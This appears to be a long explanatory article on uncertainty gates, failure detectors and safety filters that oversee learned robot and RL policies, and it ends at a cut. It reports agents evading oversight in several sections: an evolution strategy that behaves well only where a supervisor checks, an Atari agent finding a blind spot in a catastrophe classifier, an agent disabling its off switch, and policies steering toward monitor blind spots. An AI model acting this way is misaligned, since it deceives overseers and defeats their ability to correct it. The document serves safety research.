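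FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone, so guessing gives 50%. If false alarms were at the intended 5%, a detector with 76% balanced accuracy would miss 43% of failures. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the averages use whichever score did best in each setting, and a team would have to choose one score in advance.

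False alarms didn't always stay near 5%. That limit holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Xu and colleagues started a towel-folding task with a crumpled towel and a stray spatula, or gave a cleaning robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one, most scores became less accurate. At times they flagged nearly every successful run. Many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable, but a mentor would still have had to answer them.

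New tasks are harder still for failure detectors. *SAFE* (2025) tested detectors on vision-language-action models, robot policies that follow written instructions for many tasks. Its own detector is a small network trained on the policy's internal features from successful and failed runs. The table compares it with logpZO and RND, the two scores that had done best for Xu and colleagues, in versions that also learned from failures. Each number is the chance, in per cent, that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

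| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 75 | 66 | 62 | 46 |
| logpZO | 80 | 71 | 64 | 52 |
| SAFE | 81 | 78 | 87 | 64 |

On new tasks with a real robot, the two older scores performed close to chance, and the new detector was only moderately better. Its false-alarm rate also exceeded the chosen level on three of five benchmarks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in simulation. For a policy that succeeded about half the time, five scores based on distance from familiar data or on the density of that data had balanced accuracies of 49% to 64% on new tasks.

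*SAFE* offers a plausible reason, which is that a general-purpose robot often meets unfamiliar tasks and succeeds at them, so unfamiliarity is a poor sign of failure. Detectors that learn from past failures partly avoid this problem. Park and colleagues raised balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier detector of this type. But these detectors predict failure directly rather than measuring epistemic uncertainty, and someone has to collect the failures they learn from.

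Shared features may also contribute to gate failures on robots. FAIL-Detect takes its image features from a network that Xu and colleagues trained jointly with the policy. They noticed that the scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on what the cameras showed.

### Would anyone notice a miss?

Some failures are much easier to detect than others. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) separates erratic failures, in which a robot's planned actions keep changing, from failures in which it steadily does something that won't complete the task. The paper's monitor, Sentinel, detects the erratic kind by comparing successive plans. For the steady kind, it uses a vision-language model to check images of the scene for progress on the task.

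The CoinRun agent runs and jumps competently all the way to the wrong end of the level, so a monitor that looked only for hesitation would detect nothing unusual until the agent got there. The delivery robot on the waxed floor would also drive normally until it had to brake. Both failures could happen to a policy trained without an uncertainty penalty, so there is little reason to think that keeping the uncertainty score out of training makes individual misses easier to notice.

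Running two detectors side by side should catch more kinds of failure, but it can also raise more false alarms. If each raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, together they could do so in up to 10%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which also presents Sentinel, warns of this effect.

A gate kept out of training makes trouble easier to notice across many runs. Training hasn't rewarded the policy for keeping handoffs down, so a sudden rise in them is good evidence that conditions have changed. A fall is harder to interpret, because the policy may be coping or may have entered situations where the gate fails to detect trouble.

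Random checks can help tell these apart. If 2% of the actions that pass the gate are missed failures, a reviewer who examines 150 passed actions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Designers could check a penalised policy the same way, but a gated system already has a mentor who could do the checking. The success of random calls in CoinRun suggests that some of the mentor's time might be well spent on situations the gate didn't flag.

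### Help that comes too late

Catching a failure is useful only if the mentor can still do something about it. In CoinRun, help at the far wall still had some value, but a mentor can't help once a robot has dropped a glass.

Detectors differ greatly in how early they give warning. One older score, which Sentinel uses for erratic failures, requires the policy to generate 256 possible plans at every step. In the simulations of Xu and colleagues, this took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for their own score, and the alarm usually came after an average successful run would have finished. The detector in *SAFE* was much faster, and with one policy in simulation it flagged 40% of eventual failures after the first step. But early warning isn't always possible. In other tests, human reviewers saw nothing wrong with many failed runs until time ran out.

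Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied the case in which some mistakes are irreparable. In their model, the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round and tries to maximise the product of these chances, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, any agent either constantly asks a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

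They also prove, more hopefully, that if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn when nothing catastrophic was at stake, then an agent exists whose rate of calls and regret (how far it falls short of a reference policy) both approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Its agent applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and both its regret and its total number of calls grow more slowly than time.

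These guarantees depend on learning from the mentor during deployment. They don't apply to the delivery robot because its policy is frozen, and the number of calls it makes at the new corridor grows in proportion to time.

### Too many calls for the mentor

A gate can also fail by firing too often. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

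Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called this an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

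Waymo doesn't say what triggers a request, so the trigger may not be an uncertainty score. But any gate can overload its mentors in this way, because a single event can make every agent uncertain at the same moment. Suppose that 1,500 cars each ask for help once in 300 minutes of driving and that an answer takes one minute. On average, five operators are busy, and a staff of 20 seems generous. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 10 minutes of driving, the same 20 operators can answer only 20 cars a minute. Each car then spends about 65 minutes waiting for every 10 it drives. (These figures are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.)

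Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but also means fewer people check the cars' decisions during a power cut.

A mentor who has time to answer may still stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

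The blog Hyrax reports more direct evidence secondhand. Testers who reviewed such requests stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it is promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. The requests also came from fixed rules, not from an uncertainty score. Still, the results show that s can be this low when requests are frequent and most are harmless. With s at 13.6%, a gate that flagged every harmful action would still let 86% of the harm through.

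## What does a policy learn if a gate can override it during training?

Some agents need a gate before deployment. A robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware can break things, so engineers often let a person or a safety program override it from the start of training. The gate then affects what the policy learns, even without an uncertainty penalty in the reward. If overrides lower the policy's return, training favours policies that avoid them.

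In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that would not lead an agent to prevent or seek interruptions. They illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts down any robot that is outside and brings it in, so the robot gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though the designers wanted it to carry boxes and set no penalty for being shut down.

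A policy can avoid an uncertainty gate's overrides just as well by entering a blind spot as by keeping to familiar ground. This is why the policy in the example of 1,000 behaviours settled on the blind spots when the gate was active in practice runs.

### The proposed action and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt describe such cases with a modified-action Markov decision process. To the usual model of reinforcement learning they add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent ends up executing action a in situation s when its policy is π. For an uncertainty gate, this function is

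P_A(a | π, s) = π(a|s) × pass(s,a) + μ(a|s) × F(s)

Here pass(s,a) is 1 if u(s,a) ≤ τ and 0 otherwise, μ(a|s) is the probability that the mentor would choose a, and F(s) is the probability that the policy proposes a flagged action. The first term covers proposals that pass the gate and the second covers handoffs.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act. It covers accidental changes too, such as a damaged motor that sometimes carries out the wrong command.

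Langlois and Everitt define two incentives that overrides can create. Under an *adversarial state incentive*, training favours policies that steer towards situations with fewer or weaker overrides, for instance by disabling an off switch. The delivery robot might learn to take a route where the uncertainty score is low. Under an *adversarial policy incentive*, training favours policies that pass the check in the current situation, either because they propose different actions or because they look harmless on inspection. The robot might learn to enter the new corridor at an odd angle for which the estimator happens to give a low score.

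### Which learning rules respond to overrides

Many learning rules keep an estimate Q(s,a) of the expected return, as HULA does. After each step they move it a little towards

r + γ × (value of the next situation, s′)

The rules differ in how they calculate the value of s′:

| Learning rule | Value of s′ | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q(s′,a′) of any action a′ | None |
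| Virtual Sarsa | Q(s′,a′) for an action a′ drawn from the policy | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q(s′,a′) for the action a′ that the agent really executes | Plans around overrides in later steps |
| Evolution strategies | No such estimate, only the total return of each policy tried | Adapts fully |

Suppose the operator now turns the delivery robot back to the known route when it reaches the new corridor, and the lost time reduces its return to 2. Going straight to the known route would return 4, and the predicted return from entering the corridor is 7. If we ignore the discount γ, Q-learning values the walk to the corridor at 7 because it assumes the robot can take the best action there. Virtual Sarsa also gives 7 because the policy proposes entering. Empirical Sarsa uses what actually happens next, so it values the walk at 2 and the robot learns to take the known route.

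If the robot does reach the corridor entrance, empirical Sarsa still rates entering at 7 and turning back at 2, so the robot proposes to enter. The rule accounts for future overrides when choosing where to go, but not for an override of the action it is choosing now. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

Evolution strategies make random changes to whole policies and keep the ones that raise the measured return. The gate affects this return, so selection can favor getting past the gate as well as raising the predicted return. If entering at an odd angle gets past the gate and brings a predicted return of 7, an evolution strategy can find and keep that behavior.

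Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to a policy that would be optimal if no overrides existed. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and a separate estimate for each action in each situation. A neural network shares its weights across situations, so overrides in one situation could still affect what it learns in others.

### A supervisor who checks a simulation

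Langlois and Everitt built a small environment with a flaw in its reward to compare the rules. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and one time in ten it ends up in the other. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 in both. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

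They trained each algorithm 100 times, and all 100 runs of an algorithm led to the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs:

| Learning rule | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
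| Evolution strategy | Real | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always worked properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy found a policy that scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Getting caught carried no penalty beyond the lost reward, and the strategy's only information about the supervisor came from the returns of the policies it tried.

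Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here, although they earn the least reward. Their policies openly try to exploit the flaw in the reward, so the supervisor learns that it needs fixing. The same argument favours a policy that keeps proposing flagged actions over one that has learned which actions pass. The first takes up more of the mentor's time, but its handoffs are still informative.

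The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training than the other rules to find its policy. A short training run with a gate could therefore look reassuring only because it ended too early.

### The off switch and the whisky

Two grid worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) show that ignoring overrides has a drawback. In each, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step.

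In the first, the shortest path crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the attempt ends. A button disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a detour. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. In the second, a flask of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves randomly most of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

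Leike and colleagues found that A2C, which adjusts action probabilities directly, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow drank the whisky, because it valued the next situation as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. When they gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it avoided the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests on slightly altered grids. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. None of the four methods produced the right behavior in both tests, because each either accounts for changes to the agent's actions or ignores them, regardless of whether an overseer or damage to the agent causes those changes.

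Leike and colleagues had linked the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about the best policy (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but still ignores overrides.

An engineer who picks Q-learning so that the policy will ignore a gate could lose that property by switching on a standard feature. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps before it estimates the value of what follows. Those sums include rewards that the agent collected while something else was changing its actions. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because, with three-step sums, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

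### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as well as it would if it were never interrupted again, no matter how often people have interrupted it. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa doesn't.

Their counterexample for Sarsa has two situations and γ = 0.5. In the first, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, or move to the second and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2. But in the second situation, an interruption forces an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. An agent that includes the interruptions in its value estimates therefore stays in the first situation, where it is never interrupted. They fix Sarsa by valuing the next situation with an action drawn from the agent's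 own policy, as virtual Sarsa does.

The result requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, including the actions that people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each interruption fail with a small probability that shrinks over time. In one of their schedules, this probability is c/ln t after t steps, with c at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps.

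An uncertainty gate that fires every time the score exceeds τ doesn't meet this condition. The agent never executes the flagged action, so its estimate for that action stays at its starting value, or at whatever a neural network extrapolates from other situations. Engineers can let some flagged actions through when the agent practises inside a learned model, where mistakes do no damage, but on a physical robot this would allow the actions the gate is meant to prevent.

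Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data, another possible fix, is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if a person steps in whenever a risky manoeuvre starts to go wrong, the remaining data contain only the attempts that went well.

They also point out that it is much simpler to finish training first and then add the interruptions to the finished policy, as a deployment-only gate does. Safe interruptibility matters for agents that must keep learning while people oversee them.

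### Which action to record

The training record for each step holds the situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. After an override, engineers have to decide whether to store the action the policy proposed or the one the agent executed. They face this choice even if they didn't pick the learning rule for how it treats overrides.

If the record holds the executed action, it correctly shows that the robot turned back and that turning back led to a return of 2. Q-learning treats this like any other experience and learns nothing bad about entering the corridor.

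If the record stores the proposed action, it pairs that action with the results of the mentor's action. In the data, entering the corridor then appears to have led to a return of 2. The gate has become part of the environment, and any algorithm that learns to do well in that environment, including Q-learning, will learn a policy that accounts for the gate's overrides.

To see the effect, add the waxed corridor to the example, with a low uncertainty score and a predicted return of 6. Suppose the robot practises in its learned model, where it has tried every route at least a few times. Q-learning then arrives at these values:

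| Route | Executed action recorded | Proposed action recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Known route | 4 | 4 |
| New corridor, flagged | 7 | 2 |
| Waxed corridor, not flagged | 6 | 6 |

If the training data records the executed action, the robot keeps heading for the flagged corridor and the operator keeps turning it back. Recording the proposed action instead teaches the robot to prefer the waxed corridor, where the gate doesn't fire. If there were no waxed corridor, recording the proposed action would work better, because the robot would go straight to the known route without the operator having to intervene.

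Leike and colleagues faced the choice between recording the proposed action and the executed one in their off-switch experiment. Rainbow ignored the interruption only after they changed their code to record the executed action. Langlois and Everitt suggest using this choice deliberately, so that the agent learns about damage to itself but not about oversight. In the whisky world, recording the proposed action, before the random change, would teach Q-learning to avoid the flask. This is possible only when the override depends solely on the situation and the proposed action, which is true of an uncertainty gate but not of a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

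Most methods for safe training make the gate part of the environment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that stop unsafe actions during training. Of the 17 general-purpose methods it lists that replace or adjust an agent's action, 11 record the proposed action, and six of those also deduct a penalty for the override. Two record only the executed action.

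Another experiment compared the options on a simulated quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft), using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. When the safety program replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones, recording the executed action made performance worse.

*Recovery RL* (2020), which trains a robot alongside a separate policy that takes over when danger is near, gives similar evidence. When the training record left out the robot's proposed actions, the robot rarely succeeded at its task, probably because a policy can't learn to stop proposing a bad action that isn't in the record.

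These results are good evidence for recording the proposed action when the check is reliable. The check in the quadrotor experiment used a mathematical model of the aircraft and never passed an unsafe action, so the policy could avoid overrides only by proposing safe ones. An uncertainty estimator may pass unsafe actions, so fewer overrides could mean that the policy has shifted toward unsafe actions that the estimator fails to flag.

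Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, need separate treatment. They make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If G is the return and b is the proposed action, then the average of

G × (gradient of ln π(b|s))

is exactly the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return with the gate switched on. A policy-gradient method that records proposals therefore adapts to the gate, as A2C did to the off switch. If the record holds the mentor's action instead, this identity fails, and the method can raise or lower the probability of actions that the policy never proposed.

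Such a method's behaviour is hard to predict when the actions it records differ from the ones it proposed. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a toy problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment tends to execute the action the policy is least likely to choose. An evolution strategy averaged 0.55 by learning to favour the worst action, so that the environment usually executed the best one. Q-learning always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor exploited it. Langlois and Everitt leave a full account of its behaviour to later work.

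### Human intervention in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, the best-known experiment on training against a learned gate, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to learn three Atari games without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

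For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person. They set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it blocked some harmless actions. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed, and was meant to stay on permanently.

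Unlike the gates above, this one acted on predicted catastrophes rather than uncertainty, and the agent received a penalty with each override. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the overrides and the penalty, but both gave the agent an incentive to get past the Blocker.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Oversight was less successful in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for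 the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker:

| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 |

The first figure for the Blocker is an average over the whole run. By late in training, the death rate had climbed almost to the level seen without oversight. Even the corrected Blocker let through about one death in every 10,000 frames, and an agent that trained for longer might have found more gaps in it.

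Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching randomly for inputs that fool the classifier. The agent didn't need to know that the Blocker existed. Some random deaths got past the Blocker and earned extra points, so training made them more frequent. A policy finds blind spots under an uncertainty penalty in the same way, though here the false reward came from the loophole in the scoring.

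Saunders and colleagues attribute the Blocker's success in Pong to the simplicity of the catastrophe. The forbidden zone is a fixed strip of the screen, and about 120 examples of attempts to enter it were enough to train the classifier. A second reason is probably that the agent could win without entering the zone, so it had no reward to gain from a gap in the Blocker, whereas in Road Runner it could gain reward by dying.

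One test in Pong suggests that the simple boundary itself mattered. The Blocker also stopped every attempt by an agent that had learned to seek catastrophes because it had previously been rewarded for entering the zone. The test doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had kept training for a reward it could get only through a gap in the Blocker.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were free to cause catastrophes once the person had stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in a game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never seemed to fall to zero. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot the consequences of the mistake as it stopped making it and no longer experienced them in training. The probability of a catastrophic action at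 times rose from about one in a billion to 0.3. With the Blocker on, the agent still attempted catastrophic actions about once in 100 games, but none succeeded.

A policy that learns to avoid overrides also makes the gate harder to build. The time that a person must spend is

time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to stay away from the zone, it made about one attempt per 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from it would take 110 days. Engineers who retrain a gate late in training, when the policy may have begun to find gaps in the gate, face the same shortage of examples.

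### A gate in the training of a real robot

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, October 2026) is closer to the uncertainty gates discussed here. It trains a robot arm to plug in a USB connector by trial and error. A learned critic estimates both the risk that an action will lead to a safety violation and its own epistemic uncertainty about that risk. If either is too high, a recovery policy trained on 200 human demonstrations takes over and moves the arm to a safer position. *SEVI* adds no penalty for an override and records what the robot actually did.

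With a gate that used both predicted risk and an uncertainty score, the robot caused an average of 15 unsafe events over three hours of training, compared with 56 for the same learning method without a gate. A gate that used only predicted risk allowed 32, so adding the uncertainty score cut the number by about half. A different learning method with a penalty for violations had 37.

In the one training run for which Shithil and Liu plot the overrides over time, they became less frequent as the robot improved. The policy may have become better at the task without learning to get around the gate. The overrides carry no penalty, and the record holds the executed action, so little in the training signal would teach the policy to avoid them. The robot also learned from 50 successful demonstrations, which may explain why it could master the task without a record of its rejected proposals. The low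 number of unsafe events also supports the view that the policy did not learn to get around the gate.

The gate had gaps that a policy could have found. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects or moved the cables, the critic detected only 57% of the unsafe runs. But three hours at ten actions per second is at most 108,000 steps, and the Road Runner agent trained for roughly 150 times as many frames before it found the corner of the screen where the Blocker failed.

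## What is lost by training without the gate that will be used at deployment?

A policy trained without the gate can't learn to get around it or to work with it, so it may keep proposing actions that the gate overrides. For example, the delivery robot heads for the new corridor every morning and the operator turns it back, so the trip earns 2 points instead of the 4 it would have earned by going straight to the known route.

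The waste can be worse if control changes hands quickly. Suppose an automatic controller takes over at the corridor and backs the robot away until the uncertainty score falls below the threshold. The policy then regains control and heads for the corridor again. If each cycle takes two seconds, control changes hands 60 times a minute and the robot delivers nothing. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. Setting a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away would slow the cycle but not end it.

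Training without the gate doesn't always hurt performance. HULA trained without its expert, yet in two of three grid worlds it did at least about as well as an agent that trained with one. The larger experiments come from robotics, where the component that overrides the policy is usually a safety filter.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each proposed action against known limits, such as a maximum speed or the edges of a room. If the action would break a limit, now or later, the filter replaces it, often with the closest action that would not. The filter has to look ahead because a drone flying fast towards a wall can be within every limit and already unable to stop. The filter in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) simulates the next 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds, using equations for the drone's motion and a bound on their error. It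 allows an action only if some sequence of controls could still bring the drone to a region where a backup controller can keep it safe.

An uncertainty gate responds to unfamiliarity, not danger, so it doesn't fire if a robot is quite certain that it is about to drive down the stairs. A safety filter with the right limits and a good model of the robot's motion would stop it. Experiments with good filters therefore show what is lost by training without the deployment check when that check is reliable, and most uncertainty scores are less reliable.

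### The drone study

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a small simulated drone in a figure of eight. The drone earned up to 1 point per time step for staying close to a reference path, so a perfect flight would score 250. But the space it was allowed to use was 5% smaller than the path, so it couldn't follow the path exactly without leaving that space.

They changed training in three ways. The filter corrected the policy's actions, the policy lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and every attempt started from a situation that the filter could certify as safe. For comparison, they trained policies without the filter, some of them with a fixed penalty for breaking a limit. They trained each version five times and tested it with the filter on and off:

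| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
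| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it cut the return by 10%, from 222.1 to 200.2. The policy had earned some of its 222.1 points by breaking the limits, so the mismatch between training and deployment explains only part of the drop. The best policy trained with the filter earned 214.1, which puts the loss from the mismatch at about 14 points.

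Training with a simple penalty for breaking a limit, and no filter, recovered nearly three quarters of those 14 points. The remaining gap of 4 points is small compared with the spread of the results, which was about 14 points for each version. On this task, the policy was handicapped mainly by not having learned the limits, and much less by training without the filter.

The filter's clearer benefit was safety during training, where the share of steps that broke a limit fell from 82.8% to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the filter could slightly exceed a limit when it found no other solution. Policies trained with all three changes also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps helps only where steps are slow or expensive to run, as on a physical robot.

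The mismatch lowered returns more on a real drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies in simulation and flew each one five times with the filter on. Out of a maximum possible return of 375, the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 263.5, and the best one trained with the filter scored 316.1. The researchers suggest that the filter interfered more here because it had to be more conservative. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking limits scored 311.7, again closing most of the gap.

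That remedy works because the limits are correct. The closest equivalent for an uncertainty gate is a penalty on the uncertainty score, which would train the policy against the same estimate the gate relies on.

### Dependence on the filter

The policy trained with a correction weight of 1 performed best of all with the filter on, but was nearly useless with it off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain how this dependence on the filter can arise. Suppose the speed limit is 2 metres per second. The filter changes a proposal of 2.1 or 5 to 2. Both proposals lead to the same flight and reward, so nothing in training favours the milder one. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

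Penalising the size of the correction breaks the tie between the two proposals. With a squared penalty and a weight of 1, their penalties are 0.01 and 9. In the drone study, a weight of 1 was too small to prevent dependence, while a weight of 10 gave the same average return with and without the filter. But at a weight of 10, turning the filter off raised the spread of returns from 14 points to 50, and the policies still broke limits, so a policy can still need the filter for safety even when its average return no longer depends on it.

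Engineers can also build the correction into the policy and differentiate through it. Aliasing then removes the part of the gradient that would have moved the policy's proposal back towards the limit. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this design than when the filter was part of the environment, but that with a suitable penalty this design could perform as well or better.

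A gate that hands over to a mentor produces an extreme form of aliasing. In a given situation, every flagged proposal hands control to the same mentor, whether its uncertainty score is just above the threshold or ten times higher. A policy trained with such a gate can learn that flagged actions earn less reward than unflagged ones, but not which flagged actions are worse than others. This matters if the mentor is unavailable, as many of Waymo's remote workers in effect were during the San Francisco power cut.

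### A study of 880 agents

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of whether agents come to depend on the filter. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the craft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second, under a speed limit that tightened as it approached.

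Two of their four filters work much like a gate with a handoff. When the craft is about to leave the safe region, a backup controller takes over completely. One filter uses a safe region that the engineers defined in advance. The other simulates the backup controller at every step to check whether it could still keep the craft safe.

They compared five ways of training. These are the results for two-dimensional docking with the predefined safe region and PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm:

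| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Average overrides per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 269 in 451 steps |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1.0 in 763 steps |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 in 349 steps |
| Filter, penalty for each override | 88% | 89% | 1.1 in 710 steps |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 371 in 371 steps |

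Agents trained without the filter proposed an unacceptable action on about 60% of steps. Agents trained with the filter but without a penalty were still overridden on about 69% of steps, as action aliasing would predict. Agents trained with either kind of penalty were overridden about once per attempt. Putting the gate into training may therefore do little to reduce the mentor's workload unless training also penalizes overrides.

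Overrides sometimes helped with the task. Adding the filter to agents trained without it raised their success rate from 47% to 60%, presumably because it stopped some of them from arriving too fast.

The last row fits the earlier analysis of policy-gradient methods, which can go wrong when trained on actions that the policy never proposed. PPO agents trained on the executed actions also did badly on the pendulum, earning 851 out of a possible 1,000 points with the filter and 307 without it. The other PPO agents earned about 988.

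None of the agents in the table lost much when the filter was removed. With the filter that simulates the backup controller, the results were quite different:

| Task and training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty for each override | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, penalty for each override | 89% | 92% |

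Penalizing agents when the filter overrode them prevented dependence on the filter in 3D but only reduced it in 2D. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, and that which ones do depends partly on the random seed. On the pendulum, the only PPO agents that became dependent were those trained on the executed actions. The others no longer needed the filter to step in by the end of training.

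One study ranks training without a filter but with a penalty for breaking limits as the most effective method overall. If the agent must also stay safe while it learns, the study recommends training with the filter and a penalty for overrides. But it judges each method by how well its agents do with the filter off. A team that intends to keep the filter on should care more about the results with it on. In two-dimensional docking with the predefined region, those results favour training with the filter by 88% to 67%.

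### When a filter costs nothing

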